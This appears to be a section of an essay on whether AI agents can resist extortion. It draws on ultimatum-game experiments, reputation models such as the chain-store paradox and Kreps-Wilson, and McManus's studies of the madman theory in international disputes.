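In the best-known brain-imaging study, published in 2003, Alan Sanfey and colleagues scanned 19 responders as they considered splits of 10 dollars, some supposedly from other people and some from a computer. Responders rejected low offers more often if they thought a person had made them. Low offers also increased activity in the anterior insula, a region associated with pain and disgust, and responders with more activity there rejected more offers. This fits the idea that rejection is emotional, but the insula is active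 in many other states too, and a correlation can't show that an emotion caused the rejection.

In a 2006 study, Daria Knoch and colleagues used magnetic pulses to disrupt part of responders' right prefrontal cortex, a region involved in self-control. The responders then accepted more of the lowest offers, though they still considered them unfair. People therefore seem to need some self-control to act on their sense of unfairness when doing so means giving up money. If rejection were an impulse that self-control normally holds back, weakening self-control should have led to more rejections.

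If anger drives rejection, a delay should also reduce it. Veronika Grimm and Friederike Mengel tested this in *Let Me Sleep on It* (2011) by making responders wait about ten minutes between seeing the offer and answering. Responders accepted fewer than 20% of low offers without the delay and 60–80% with it. This suggests that a threatener could get an angry target to give in by letting it calm down first.

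Other experiments with delays have given mixed results. Ronald Bosman, Joep Sonnemans and Marcel Zeelenberg found in 2001 that an hour's wait made no difference. Jörg Oechssler, Andreas Roider and Patrick Schmitz later ran a large internet experiment with a 24-hour delay, which reduced rejections when players were dividing lottery tickets for large prizes but not when they were dividing small amounts of cash. So waiting sometimes makes people more willing to accept, but the effect is not reliably as large as the one Grimm and Mengel found. For language models, reasoning before answering may be a counterpart to the delay. Tak, Banayeeanzade and colleagues (2026) found in *Sparks of Rationality* that it pushed models towards maximising expected gains.

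Some evidence for emotional commitment comes from rejections that don't hurt the proposer. In *The private rejection of unfair offers and emotional commitment*, Toshio Yamagishi and colleagues (2009) used an "impunity game", in which a responder who rejects an offer loses her own share but the proposer keeps his. Unfair offers were rejected by 60–70% of responders in the ordinary ultimatum game and by 30–40% in the impunity game. The rate was similar in a private version of the impunity game, in which the proposer never learned of the rejection.

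These responders' rejections didn't punish anyone, send a message or make the outcome more equal. Yamagishi and colleagues concluded that a disposition to reject unfairness operates even where it does no good, as one would expect if emotions work as commitments. In a one-off private game, this disposition only loses the responder money. But someone who rejects even then is unlikely to back down when a rejection costs money but achieves something, which makes the disposition believable in other situations. About half of the usual rejections disappeared, though, so many people seem willing to give up money only if doing so affects the proposer.

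Another way to test for anger is to compare responders who react to an actual offer with responders who use the strategy method, which means stating in advance which offers they would reject. Chiara Aina and others made this comparison in a small version of the ultimatum game. According to Dufwenberg and colleagues' summary, responders who had expected a good offer were more likely to punish a bad one when they faced it directly, but not when they stated a rule beforehand. Frustration therefore seems to affect decisions made in the moment. The pattern was clearer for women than for men.

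Studies disagree about whether people refuse more when they decide in advance. Oosterbeek and colleagues found that responders were less willing to accept offers under the strategy method, in which they choose their responses before seeing an offer, and that proposers offered more. Jordi Brandts and Gary Charness, in a wider survey of experiments that compared this method with responding to actual moves, found that people used costly punishment less when they chose in advance. These results suggest that people can form a rule of refusing low offers without first becoming angry. Whether they refuse more under that rule than they would when angry depends on the experiment. An AI agent that settles its policy in advance resembles a responder under the strategy method, except that the agent might go back on its policy, which a person in a laboratory can't do.

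The evidence on mental load gives little reason to think that limited thought protects responders. Matthias Sutter, Martin Kocher and Sabine Strauß found in 2003 that responders under severe time pressure rejected more offers, but the difference disappeared as they played more rounds. Eliran Halali and colleagues reported in 2014 that responders who had just done a tiring mental task rejected more unfair offers. They attributed this to "ego depletion", the theory that self-control runs down with use. However, 23 laboratories jointly tried to reproduce a standard depletion effect in 2016, with more than 2,000 participants, and found almost no effect.

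Sebastian Olschewski, Jörg Rieskamp and Benjamin Scheibehenne (2018) gave people a memory task to do while they made risky, delayed and strategic choices. The task mostly made their choices less consistent and did little to change their preferences. If this holds for ultimatum offers, a distracted responder will reject some good offers and accept some bad ones. That inconsistency wouldn't deter anyone who could try twice. On balance, the experiments suggest that anger contributes to rejection, but they don't show that people reject offers because they have thought too little.

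### Refusing a year's income

Most of these experiments use small sums, and the median sum in the studies that Oosterbeek and colleagues combined was about 10 dollars. Turning down 2 dollars is a cheap way to express annoyance. Extortion usually involves more than that, so it matters whether people still reject low offers when they would miss the money.

For a long time, it seemed that responders would still reject low offers when the stakes were high. Cameron (1995), in *Raising the Stakes in the Ultimatum Game*, ran the game in Indonesia with sums up to three times what the average participant spent in a month. Responders were about as willing to reject an offer of a given percentage as they had been with small sums, and proposers became slightly more generous. Across the studies that Oosterbeek and colleagues combined, however, rejections became less common as the sum grew.

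Proposers rarely make very low offers when the stakes are high, so there are few chances to see whether anyone would reject them. In *Stakes Matter in Ultimatum Games* (2011), Andersen, Ertaç and colleagues therefore designed their experiment to produce low offers. They ran it in Indian villages and varied the sum by a factor of 1,000. According to a blog summary of the study, *On Varying the Stakes in Ultimatum Games (2011)* (2015), responders rejected more than a quarter of offers when the sum was worth about a month's income, and 1 of 24 when it was worth about a year's income.

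If anything, responders had more reason to reject at the highest stakes, because proposers offered a smaller percentage as the sum grew. But 20% of a year's income is more than ten weeks' pay, and hardly anyone will give that up to punish a stranger. With only 24 offers, the true rejection rate could be as high as about 20%. Even so, Andersen and colleagues found that responders were less likely to reject the same percentage when the stakes were high, which is hard to explain as chance in one small group.

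The result also explains why Cameron could find no effect from raising the stakes. The largest stakes there were worth three months' spending, while the sharp drop in rejections in India came between a month's income and a year's. People seem to keep rejecting unfair offers even when they lose fairly large sums by doing so, but give in when the sums get larger still. An agent with a fixed amount of anger has the same weakness against extortion, because a large enough threat would make it give in.

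### Why refusing an extortionist is harder

A responder who rejects an unfair offer of 20 out of 100 gives up a gain of 20 but is no worse off than before the game, whereas someone who refuses a committed extortionist suffers a loss.

Experiments on sharing losses come a little closer to extortion. In a typical one, each player receives 10 dollars, and the two then have to divide a 10-dollar loss. If the responder rejects the proposed division, each loses all 10 dollars. The possible final amounts are the same as in the ordinary game, but the players think of them as losses.

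Theory doesn't settle how responders should behave when they share losses instead of gains. They should accept worse splits if they mainly hate losing money, but demand better ones if unfairness bothers them more when losses are involved. Cochard and Flage combined 33 studies of loss-sharing in ultimatum and dictator games and found that responders demanded significantly more than when sharing gains. These games differ from extortion, though, because the experimenter imposes the loss rather than the proposer, and even a responder who rejects leaves with no less money than she had on arrival.

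The usual explanations for rejection also apply differently to extortion. One of them is inequality aversion, which Cochard and Flage use in their model. A responder who is worse off than the proposer values an outcome at

$$\text{own payoff} - \alpha \times (\text{proposer's payoff} - \text{own payoff})$$

where $\alpha$ measures how much she dislikes being behind. Rejection gives both players zero, so she accepts an offer only if it is at least a share $\alpha/(1+2\alpha)$ of the sum. With $\alpha$ at 0.75, she rejects anything below 30%. However large $\alpha$ becomes, she never rejects half or more.

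The same preference for equal outcomes would make a target pay. In the running example, paying leaves the threatener at +9 and the target at −10, a gap of 19. Refusing leaves them at −6 and −30, a gap of 24. Refusing leaves the target both worse off and further behind, so a target that dislikes being behind has two reasons to pay. An AI agent trained to care about equal outcomes could reject every unfair offer in an ultimatum game and still pay every committed extortionist.

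Yamagishi's private rejections are more relevant here, because those responders refused even though it increased inequality. A desire to punish could also lead a target to refuse, but punishing an extortionist is expensive compared with punishing a stingy proposer:

| Refusal | Cost to the one refusing | Loss to the other party | Cost per unit of loss |
|---|---|---|---|
| Rejecting 20 out of 100 | 20 | 80 | 0.25 |
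| Rejecting 30 out of 100 | 30 | 70 | 0.43 |
| Rejecting 50 out of 100 | 50 | 50 | 1.00 |
| Refusing to pay 10 under a threat of 30 | 20 | 15 | 1.33 |

The cost in the last row is the difference between losing 30 and losing 10. By that measure, refusing the threat is like rejecting an offer of 57 out of 100, which hardly anyone does. A threat may well make people angrier than a low offer does, so they may be willing to give up more to punish it, but ultimatum games don't measure how much more. Refusing also costs more as the threatened harm grows. At a harm of 300, the target gives up 290 to cost the threatener 15. A responder would have to reject an offer of 95 out of 100 to give up as much for each unit of punishment.

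## What bargaining theory says about a chance of being obstinate

A calculating agent can sometimes get the benefits of refusal without being built to refuse. Threateners only have to suspect that it might be an obstinate type, which in bargaining models is a player who holds to one demand or refusal whatever the consequences. Refusing can then be the agent's best choice if it keeps that suspicion alive and the suspicion deters later threateners. In some models, a one-in-a-hundred chance that the agent is obstinate is enough to stop most threats. Economists found this while trying to explain why large firms start price wars against small ones, after Reinhard Selten had produced an argument that a reputation for fighting should be worthless.

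### The chain-store paradox

In 1978, Selten described a chain store with branches in 20 towns. In each town, one after another, a local competitor decides whether to open a rival shop. If it does, the store can share the market or start a price war. Rosenthal (1981), in *Games of Perfect Information, Predatory Pricing and the Chain-Store Paradox*, gives the payoffs for each town:

| Outcome | Competitor | Chain store |
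|---|---|---|
| Competitor stays out | 1 | 5 |
| Competitor enters, store shares the market | 2 | 2 |
| Competitor enters, store starts a price war | 0 | 0 |

The store is in much the same position as an extortion target. Sharing the market is like paying, and a price war is like refusing, since it hurts the newcomer but leaves the store worse off than sharing would.

Intuitively, a chain store should fight the first few competitors to scare off the rest. In *The Chain-Store Paradox Revisited*, Trockel (1986) considers a store that fights the first seven, after which the next nine stay out. The store earns 45 from those nine markets alone, more than the 40 it would earn by sharing all 20.

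Backward induction gives a different answer. In the twentieth town there is nobody left to scare, so the store shares the market, and the competitor, foreseeing this, enters. In the nineteenth town, a price war can't change what will happen in the twentieth, so the store shares there too. The same reasoning applies to every earlier town, so all 20 competitors enter. Even if the store has fought 15 price wars, the sixteenth competitor should still expect it to share. Likewise, a target that everyone knows to be calculating pays each of 20 committed extortionists, however often it has refused before.

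Selten accepted the logic but expected well-informed people to disobey it, and he looked to the limits of human rationality for an explanation. Rosenthal thought that players should never be completely sure what others will do, even when the best choice is obvious. The last competitor might think the store will probably share but not be certain, so it expects to gain less by entering. That gives the store slightly more reason to fight in the nineteenth town, which adds to the doubt of the competitor there. Small doubts can grow quickly this way. In another game Rosenthal used as an illustration, a 10% chance of a mistake at the last move became 22% at the move before, and kept rising at earlier moves until it reached certainty.

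### A suspicion of one in a hundred

In Kreps and Wilson's *Reputation and Imperfect Information* (1982), all players are fully rational, but competitors think there is a small chance that the store enjoys price wars.

The model carries over to a target that faces a series of committed extortionists. Each can make one threat, and each knows how the target responded to all earlier ones. An extortionist gains $b$ if the target pays, gets $b - 1$ (a loss) if it refuses, and gets 0 if it makes no threat. If the target refuses with probability $r$, a threat brings in $b - r$ on average, so $b$ is the refusal threshold. It was 0.6 in the running example, but here it is 0.5 to make the arithmetic easier. Suppose the demand is 10 and the harm is 18, so that refusing leaves the target 8 worse off than paying.

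Let $z$ be the extortionists' current estimate of the chance that the target is obstinate, and $n$ the number of extortionists left, including the one about to decide. Kreps and Wilson show that this extortionist makes no threat if

$$z > b^n$$

With $z$ at 0.01, this holds as long as seven or more extortionists are left, because $0.5^7$ is 0.0078, which is below 0.01, while $0.5^6$ is 0.0156, which is above it. Out of 20 extortionists, the first 14 therefore hold back, although each thinks the target is 99% likely to be an ordinary calculating agent.

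The last extortionist in the series knows that a calculating target will pay, because it no longer has a reputation to protect. He is deterred only if he puts the chance that the target is obstinate above 0.5. With two extortionists left, a calculating target has some reason to refuse, since that might scare off the last one. But if calculating targets always refused, the last extortionist would learn nothing from a refusal and would make his threat anyway, so refusing would achieve nothing. If they always paid, a refusal would prove that the target was obstinate and scare him off, which would make refusing worthwhile. A calculating target therefore refuses at random, just often enough that a refusal leaves the next extortionist undecided.

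With $n$ extortionists left, a refusal has to raise the estimate to $b^{n-1}$ to have that effect. Bayes' rule then fixes the overall chance of refusal, counting both kinds of target, at $z/b^{n-1}$, or at 1 if that figure is larger. With $z$ still at 1%, this gives:

| Extortionists left | Chance of refusal | Does the next one make a threat? |
|---|---|---|
| 8 or more | 100% | No |
| 7 | 64% | No |
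| 6 | 32% | Yes |

If the target refuses the first threat, with six extortionists left, the estimated chance that it is obstinate rises from 1% to about 3%. The next extortionist then stays away with probability 0.8. This makes a calculating target indifferent between refusing and paying, because by refusing it loses an extra 8 now and saves 10 later with probability 0.8. If it pays, everybody learns that it is calculating, and all the remaining extortionists collect.

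Over the whole series, a calculating target loses 60 on average, the same as if it had paid each of the last six. If everyone knew it was calculating, it would lose 200. An obstinate target that extortionists thought had only a 1% chance of being obstinate would lose about 63, because it would refuse even the last threat. The suspicion therefore protects both kinds of target about equally, though the calculating one does slightly better.

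A smaller suspicion that the target is obstinate deters extortionists almost as well. If they put the chance at one in a thousand, the first 11 of 20 hold back, and in a series of 1,000 all but the last nine do. If they put it at exactly zero, Selten's argument applies again and all of them make threats. Kreps and Wilson prove that this behavior is essentially the only equilibrium of the model if a refusal never makes a target look less obstinate.

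### When a calculating target gives up

The exact count of 14 depends on the harm being less than twice the demand. The running example doesn't meet this condition, because the harm is 30 and the demand is 10. Kreps and Wilson say that in such cases the equilibrium keeps its basic form, with no threats while enough extortionists are left, but that play near the end is more complicated. If the harm is 300, a target that refuses loses 290 more than one that pays, which equals 29 payments. A calculating target therefore has no reason to refuse unless doing so prevents at least 29 later threats. This makes a reputation for refusing least useful against a rare threat of disaster, which is also where fixed refusal is most dangerous.

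Milgrom and Roberts (1982), in *Predation, Reputation, and Entry Deterrence*, reached similar results with a different kind of suspicion. In their model, the store never enjoys fighting, but competitors suspect that it may be following a simple rule, such as always fighting or always sharing. This is closer to the case of an AI agent, since a developer could well have given it such a rule. Milgrom and Roberts point out that without this suspicion, the store's past behaviour would not help predict what it does next.

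They also allow for competitors with such poor alternatives that they enter even when they are certain to face a price war. In extortion, these correspond to stray threats. Let $s$ be the share of extortionists who would threaten even a certain refuser, and $\rho$ the weight that the target gives to the next encounter compared with the present one. In the terms of the running example, their condition for a calculating target to build a reputation, when the series is long, becomes

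$$\rho\,(1 - s) > 1 - \frac{d}{h}$$

With $\rho$ close to 1, this means that $s$ must be below $d/h$, or one in three at a harm of 30. The limit is the same as for fixed refusal, but above it a calculating target stops pretending to be obstinate and pays. The limit is lower if the target cares less about the future. With $\rho$ at 0.9, it keeps refusing only if fewer than about 26% of extortionists make stray threats. With $\rho$ below two thirds, it pays the first extortionist even if there are no stray threats.

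Milgrom and Roberts mention some evidence that firms behave like this. Early twentieth-century government studies in Britain and the United States found that shipping companies used "fighting ships" to undercut new rivals. But Milgrom and Roberts concede that it is hard to tell whether the companies were trying to deter later rivals or just to get rid of the current ones.

A more serious difficulty is that the result depends on what people suspect. Kreps and Wilson themselves thought a theorist could probably get any outcome by choosing the right small doubt, and that game theory offers no way to choose it. Suppose extortionists suspect the target of always refusing when the harm is 30 but always paying when it is 300. A calculating target that imitated this type would invite threats of 300. An agent's owner therefore has to care about which kind of obstinacy people suspect, as well as how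 strongly they suspect it.

### When the threatener may be obstinate too

In the series above, only the target had a reputation to protect, because each extortionist appeared once. Kreps and Wilson show that the results would be the same if one extortionist came back 20 times, as long as everybody knew he was calculating. If he might be obstinate too, the two sides play a game of Chicken. Each keeps fighting in the hope that the other will give in first, and both look more obstinate after each round in which neither gives in.

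Kreps and Wilson solve a version in which the two sides meet continuously over a fixed period. An obstinate extortionist here is one who gains by making threats even if the target always refuses. The sides are evenly matched when

$$z_{\text{extortionist}} = (z_{\text{target}})^m$$

where $m$ is the product of two ratios. The first is the extortionist's gain from a payment divided by his loss from a refusal, which is 9/6 in the running example. The second is the target's extra cost of refusing divided by the demand, which is 20/10. So $m$ is 3. Against an extortionist who is obstinate with probability 1%, the target needs the following reputation to be his equal:

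| Threatened harm | $m$ | Chance of obstinacy the target needs |
|---|---|---|
| 18 | 1.2 | 2% |
| 30 | 3 | 22% |
| 300 | 43.5 | 90% |

A calculating target with a weaker reputation than this does no better on average than if it always paid. The size of the harm doesn't affect the refusal threshold, but it matters a great deal here because it determines how long it is worthwhile for the target to hold out.

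Abreu and Gul (2000), in *Bargaining and Reputation*, studied a single negotiation between two players over how to divide a sum worth 1. Player $i$ demands a share $\alpha_i$, and the two demands add up to more than 1. The negotiation lasts until one player concedes. The other player then gets its full demand, and the player who conceded gets what is left. Player $i$ discounts the future at a rate $r_i$, so a share is worth less to it the later it arrives. With probability $z_i$, player $i$ is obstinate and never concedes.

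Real negotiators can make other offers while they hold out, but Abreu and Gul prove that this hardly affects the outcome if offers can follow each other quickly. A player who departs from its original demand shows that it is calculating rather than obstinate, and then it does best to concede almost at once, so the only real decision is how long to hold out.

A calculating player $j$ is willing to wait only if the chance that $i$ will concede makes up for the delay. Since $j$ could have $1 - \alpha_i$ immediately, waiting costs it $r_j(1 - \alpha_i)$ per unit of time. If $i$ concedes, $j$ gets $\alpha_j$ instead, an improvement of $\alpha_i + \alpha_j - 1$. These balance when $i$ concedes at the rate

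$$\lambda_i = \frac{r_j\,(1 - \alpha_i)}{\alpha_i + \alpha_j - 1}$$

Only calculating players concede, so a player who is still holding out looks more and more obstinate. If $i$ has no chance of conceding at the very start, its reputation is complete, meaning that it is certainly obstinate, at time

$$T_i = \frac{-\ln z_i}{\lambda_i}$$

Both reputations must be complete at the same moment. If player 1's were complete first, a calculating player 2 would see that waiting was hopeless and concede immediately. Player 1 would foresee this and stop conceding shortly beforehand, which contradicts the constant rate of concession. So the player with the larger $T$ must concede at the start with some probability. If it doesn't concede then, it looks more obstinate, which brings the two times together.

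Suppose that both players demand 0.6 and have discount rates of 0.1, but that player 1 is obstinate with probability 10% and player 2 with probability 1%. Each then concedes at a rate of

$$\lambda = \frac{0.1 \times 0.4}{0.2} = 0.2$$

Player 1's reputation would be complete at time 11.5 and player 2's at 23.0. Player 2 therefore concedes at the start with probability 0.9. If it doesn't, the chance that it is obstinate rises from 1% to 10%, and both reputations would then be complete at the same time. The 0.9 allows for the possibility that player 2 is obstinate and can't concede. Levin (2006) explains, in lecture notes also called *Bargaining and Reputation*, that the probability is higher for a player that knows it is calculating. In this case it is 0.9/0.99, or about 91%.

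A calculating player 1 expects

$$0.9 \times 0.6 + 0.1 \times 0.4 = 0.58$$

and a calculating player 2 expects 0.40, which is what it gets by conceding immediately.

With equal demands and equal patience, player 2's chance of conceding at the start depends only on the ratio of the two probabilities of obstinacy, so it would be the same if they were one in a thousand and one in ten thousand. If both were 10%, neither player would concede at the start, each would expect to get 0.40, and the delay would use up the remaining 0.20.

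Player 1 can easily lose its advantage by demanding too much. If it demands 0.8 with the same 10% chance of being obstinate, its concession rate falls to 0.05 and player 2's to 0.1. Both reputations are then complete at time 46, so player 2 no longer has to concede at the start. Player 1's expected payoff falls from 0.58 to 0.40, and player 2's from 0.40 to 0.20. A more patient player 2 can also cancel the advantage. If player 1 keeps its demand at 0.6 but player 2's discount rate is 0.05 instead of 0.1, the players are again evenly matched.

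This model fits extortion best when the harm builds up over time, as when a hospital can't use its files until it settles with a ransomware gang. The two sides divide what they save by settling. If the hospital discounts delay five times as heavily as the gang and each side demands 60% of those savings, the hospital needs a 40% chance of being obstinate to match a gang with a 1% chance. The model fits a bomb threat badly, because refusing leads to a single large loss.

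Abreu and Gul also let both players' chances of being obstinate shrink towards zero at the same rate. If each player could be imitating any of many obstinate types, the delay disappears and player $i$ gets a share of about $r_j/(r_i + r_j)$, so equally patient players split the sum evenly. Players who have only a tiny suspicion that the other is obstinate therefore compromise, and a calculating target would still pay something.

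The outcome is much more one-sided if only one player might be obstinate. Myerson's 1991 textbook, which Abreu and Gul cite, shows that the other player then gives in with almost no delay, however small the chance of obstinacy. A target who might be obstinate would therefore gain against a threatener known to be calculating. But a threatener who has visibly bound himself to carry out a threat is almost certain to be obstinate, and then a 1% suspicion that the target is obstinate doesn't help the target. This gives both sides another reason to race to commit first.

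### Agents that are anonymous, used once or open to inspection

Under the right conditions, an AI agent could benefit if the other side even slightly suspects that it might be obstinate, but common ways of using such agents would remove some of those conditions.

An anonymous agent has no record that threateners can check, so it gains nothing for itself by refusing, just like a responder in an anonymous ultimatum game. When opponents can see a player's record, refusing can help. Drew Fudenberg and David Levine proved in 1989 that a sufficiently patient player can then get at least what it would have got by committing itself, as long as its opponents think it might be committed. *Equilibrium Behaviors in Repeated Games* (2020) discusses how this applies to deterring competitors. The 1989 proof assumes that opponents remember everything, but *Reputation Effects under Short Memories* (2022)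 obtains the same guarantee in one class of games when opponents remember only a few recent encounters.

The record has to be hard to tamper with. *Reputation Effects with Endogenous Records* (2023) finds that a player who can erase parts of its own history takes longer to build a reputation and is worse off as a result. If an agent's operator can delete payments from the logs, a log with no payments is weak evidence that the agent is obstinate. Governments that refuse to pay ransoms have the same problem, because other governments pay secretly.

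An agent that someone uses once and then discards has no later threats to deter. With one extortionist left, the rule $z > b^n$ requires a suspicion above 50%, so a 1% suspicion has no effect. Such an agent can still build a reputation within a single long negotiation, as in Abreu and Gul's model. It might also share a reputation with other agents. The online summary *Kreps (1990)* (2016) describes a 1990 book chapter in which Kreps treated a reputation as something that can belong to a lasting name instead of an individual. A company could deploy thousands of short-lived agents under one name, and each would have a reason to protect that name if it cared about the company's losses. But in the Kreps and Wilson model a single payment reveals that the target is calculating, so one agent that paid could reveal that the others are calculating too.

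A milder version of the same problem arises if everyone knows when the operator will shut down an agent, because the last few extortionists then succeed. Milgrom and Roberts show that when the series of possible threats has no end, refusal can be credible even if nobody suspects the target of being obstinate. However, many other outcomes are also equilibria in that case, presumably including the one in which the target always pays.

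If threateners can fully inspect an agent and see that it is calculating, refusing won't convince them otherwise, and Selten's argument applies. Trockel tried to show that reputation could work even here, by supposing that the store decides how to respond in each town before learning whether the competitor has entered. Deciding to fight then costs the store nothing if the competitor stays out, and an equilibrium exists in which the store plans to fight and competitors believe it. He conceded that this equilibrium is no more plausible than before in a single town, and relied on repetition to make it convincing. But in any one town, planning to fight is still never better than planning to share, and it is worse if the competitor enters. The store also has to stick to its plan when that happens, which a calculating agent finds difficult.

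Kreps and Wilson describe another exception, which they credit to Paul Milgrom. The store may still deter its competitors even if they all know it is calculating, as long as they aren't sure that the others know. Each then fears that the store will fight to impress the rest. For AI agents, this suggests that private inspections weaken deterrence less than a published report does. If 20 extortionists each test a copy of the agent in secret, all of them may learn that it would eventually pay and still hold back. They would have no reason to hold back if they all read the same report and knew that the others had read it.

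Inspection helps an agent that really does refuse. In the series of 20, an obstinate target loses about 63 when extortionists put the chance of its obstinacy at 1%. When they are certain of it, the target loses only to stray threats. Governments that want to refuse hostage-takers are in a similar position. In *To Bargain or Not To Bargain*, Lapan and Sandler (1988) asked when a government would want to commit in advance to not negotiating. According to *Terrorism and game theory* (2003), they found that such a pledge works only if it is credible, if neither side is uncertain about the other's situation, if the terrorists gain only from successful negotiation, and if the government spends enough on security. All four conditions are doubtful in practice, and the article suggests something like a constitutional amendment to stop governments from breaking the pledge.

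An owner whose agent always refuses should therefore make this as easy as possible to check, while an owner whose agent calculates whether to give in has a reason to keep it opaque, so that others can't tell whether it would refuse. Some political leaders have similarly tried to gain from a reputation for being mad.

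## The madman theory and its record

Richard Nixon named the tactic in 1968, when he told his campaign adviser H. R. Haldeman how he hoped to end the Vietnam War. "I call it the Madman Theory, Bob," he said. His staff would let the North Vietnamese know that Nixon was obsessed with communism, that nobody could restrain him when he was angry, and that he had his hand on the nuclear button. He expected Ho Chi Minh to be in Paris within two days, begging for peace. The political scientist Roseanne McManus quotes this conversation from Haldeman's memoir in *Revisiting the Madman Theory* and finds the same idea in earlier work by Ellsberg and Schelling.

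Ellsberg presented the idea in a March 1959 lecture, "The Political Uses of Madness", about two weeks after his lecture on blackmail. He imagined a leader who demands something from another country and threatens a war that would ruin both. A sane leader wouldn't start such a war, so the threat works better if the leader is "convincingly mad". Ellsberg described two ways to seem mad. A leader can be unpredictable, so the other side thinks he might do anything. Or he can calculate consistently but with abnormal aims, for example if he doesn't mind war or will accept only total victory.

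Ellsberg wrote of a blackmailer who seems "at least 1% likely to do anything". In the running example, a target who sees a 1% chance of the threat being carried out would pay 10 only if the threatened harm exceeded 1,000. The madman theory therefore suits nuclear weapons much better than most other threats.

Schelling made a similar point about mental patients, who can get their way because people believe their threats to harm themselves. Ellsberg later told McManus that he had meant to warn Americans about how their adversaries might behave, not to give advice, and Schelling wasn't giving advice either. According to a commentary on Tufts University's website, neither man thought the tactic would work well in the long run.

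Nixon tried the madman strategy in 1969, without success. *The Predictable Hazards of Unpredictability* (Seitz and Talmadge, 2020) describes how he secretly put some American nuclear forces on alert, hoping to alarm the Soviet Union into pressing North Vietnam to negotiate. He chose forces that the American public and allies wouldn't notice, so the alert had no obvious connection with Vietnam. Soviet policymakers later said in interviews that they had noticed the changes but had no idea what they were for. The alert also led the air force to relax some safety rules, and a nuclear-armed B-52 nearly had an accident. A clearer signal might have failed too, since Soviet officials knew Nixon as a shrewd politician who regularly exaggerated his intentions.

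### Do others leave mad leaders alone?

The madman theory is about making threats, so it applies only indirectly to resisting them. Seeming mad helps a threatener by making the target more afraid to refuse, whereas a target needs to make the threatener more afraid of being refused. As McManus notes, Ellsberg thought madness could help "on either side of the bargaining table", and up to a point the logic is the same. A target that would rather lose 30 than pay 10 has abnormal aims in Ellsberg's sense, and a threatener who knows this has no reason to threaten it. The target's task even looks easier, because the target only has to get others to leave it alone, while the threatener has to get somebody to hand something over.

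Others may attack a target because they think it is mad, including some who never planned to extort anything. The closest evidence is how often countries challenge leaders they think are mad, compared with other leaders.

McManus (2020), in *Crazy Like a Fox?*, ran the first large-sample test of the madman theory. She scored leaders' reputations for madness from the words that news reports used about them, so the scores measure how mad a leader seemed to others, whether or not he was. She then studied militarised disputes, in which one country threatens, displays or uses force against another. She measured general deterrence by whether one country started a dispute with another in a given year. She measured success in a crisis by whether the target responded with threats or force of its own, since a leader who starts a dispute does better if the opponent doesn't respond.

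The deterrence analysis has 62,384 observations of pairs of leaders, and the crisis analysis has 759. Taking the average rates in the data as the starting point, her estimates work out roughly as follows:

| Leader's reputation for madness | A given country starts a dispute with the leader in a year | Opponent responds when the leader starts a dispute | Leader responds when an opponent starts a dispute |
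|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0.7% | 42% | 42% |
| Slight | 1.1% | 35% | 34% |
| Strong | 6% | 59% | 22% |

A strong reputation for madness was associated with many more challenges. The uncertainty range for the 6% figure is about 3% to 10%, and even 3% is more than four times the average. A slight reputation was associated with a smaller increase, which McManus puts at 1.4 times, averaged over all cases. In the two crisis columns, the differences for slight reputations could easily be due to chance.

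In the last column, leaders with a strong reputation for madness seem to have hit back less often than others, which is odd if people fear provoking a madman, as the theory holds. But this estimate loses statistical significance in several of McManus's checks, so the difference may not be real.

The extra challenges may not all come from the reputation. Leaders whom reporters call mad tend to have enemies already, and a government that plans to attack a leader may call him mad first. McManus controlled for how many disputes each leader had recently started, military power, distance, and the time since the two countries' last dispute. The result held when she left out quotations, used only non-American news sources, or dropped English-speaking Western countries. When she kept only pairs of countries that had been in a dispute within the previous 15 years, the estimated effect shrank by about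 two fifths. Saddam Hussein appears in 12 of the 20 observations that influence the result most, but the effect remained when she left out the most extreme reputations.

The results are more mixed for leaders who started disputes themselves. A strong reputation for madness made opponents more likely to respond, but that estimate rests on only about 15 disputes. A slight reputation for madness helped if the leader's country had less than about 40% of the two countries' combined military capabilities. If the country had 20%, the estimates imply that a slight reputation cut the chance of a response from 42% to about 15%. This condition comes from a correction that McManus published after finding an error in her measure of military power.

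McManus argues that seeming mad hurts leaders because it makes their promises of peace hard to believe. A country that gives in to a powerful madman may expect him to attack again, so it resists. This fits the crisis results, where a strong reputation for madness did more harm the more powerful the leader's country was. It doesn't fit the deterrence results, where weak leaders suffered more from seeming mad. Perhaps other countries challenged them because they seemed dangerous and were easy to beat.

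### Four kinds of madness

A single score for madness mixes together leaders who behave very differently. In *Revisiting the Madman Theory*, McManus separates them by asking two things. Does the leader weigh consequences but have extreme preferences, or does he sometimes fail to weigh consequences at all, for example because he is angry? And does this happen only over one issue or after a particular provocation, or all the time? She gives one case for each combination, based on how the leader's opponents saw him, and predicts how each kind of madness affects bargaining:

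| | Confined to one issue or trigger | General |
|---|---|---|
| Extreme preferences | Hitler over the Sudetenland: helpful | Saddam Hussein: harmful |
| Failure to weigh consequences | Khrushchev over Berlin: potentially helpful | Muammar Qaddafi: harmful |

In 1938, British officials believed Hitler would fight for the Sudetenland, the largely German-speaking part of Czechoslovakia, whatever the consequences. He had assured the prime minister, Neville Chamberlain, that it was his last territorial demand in Europe, and some officials at least hoped this was true. Britain and France gave in because that seemed likely to bring peace and refusing seemed certain to mean war.

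Twenty years later, Soviet leader Nikita Khrushchev gave the Western powers six months to accept new arrangements for West Berlin. Western officials mostly thought he would not consider Berlin worth a war, but some feared he might start one in a rage. The British were ready to make concessions. President Eisenhower thought Berlin important enough to risk war, and Khrushchev dropped the ultimatum in 1959. McManus concludes that a possible outburst works only on opponents who can't tolerate that much risk, so it should help less than extreme preferences that leave no doubt a leader would fight.

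An AI agent that refuses extortion but is otherwise ordinary has extreme preferences about one thing, which is the kind of madness McManus considers most useful. It trades and swerves to avoid boulders like any calculating agent, but it behaves as if giving in to a threat were worse than any harm. Its preference could be called general because it covers every threat from anybody, but other people can still avoid trouble by not threatening it. General madness is harmful in McManus's theory because it leaves other people no way to avoid trouble by behaving well.

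That changes if the agent treats ordinary hard bargaining as extortion. A supplier who raises his prices and gets the response meant for blackmailers will reasonably conclude that the agent is difficult to deal with in general.

An agent that refuses because threats make it angry is more like Khrushchev. Nobody can be sure what it will do, so a refusal may not seem likely enough to deter threats. An agent that broke deals or attacked people for no apparent reason would be closer to Qaddafi, as the Reagan administration saw him.

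The case studies are weak evidence for these predictions. McManus could study only a few well-documented leaders, and she presents the cases only as a plausibility check. They also show how badly outsiders can misjudge what kind of madman they face. Britain and France accepted Hitler's assurances, and he took Prague less than six months later. After a few such misjudgments, people may not believe an agent that says it is unreasonable only about extortion, even when it is telling the truth.

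### Yielding has to bring peace

A threat works only if the target expects to be better off by giving in. Schelling pointed out that "one more step and I shoot" deters only somebody who believes he won't be shot if he stops. Seeming mad may make a threat more believable, but it may also make it harder to convince the target that giving in will prevent the harm. Seitz and Talmadge call this the assurance problem.

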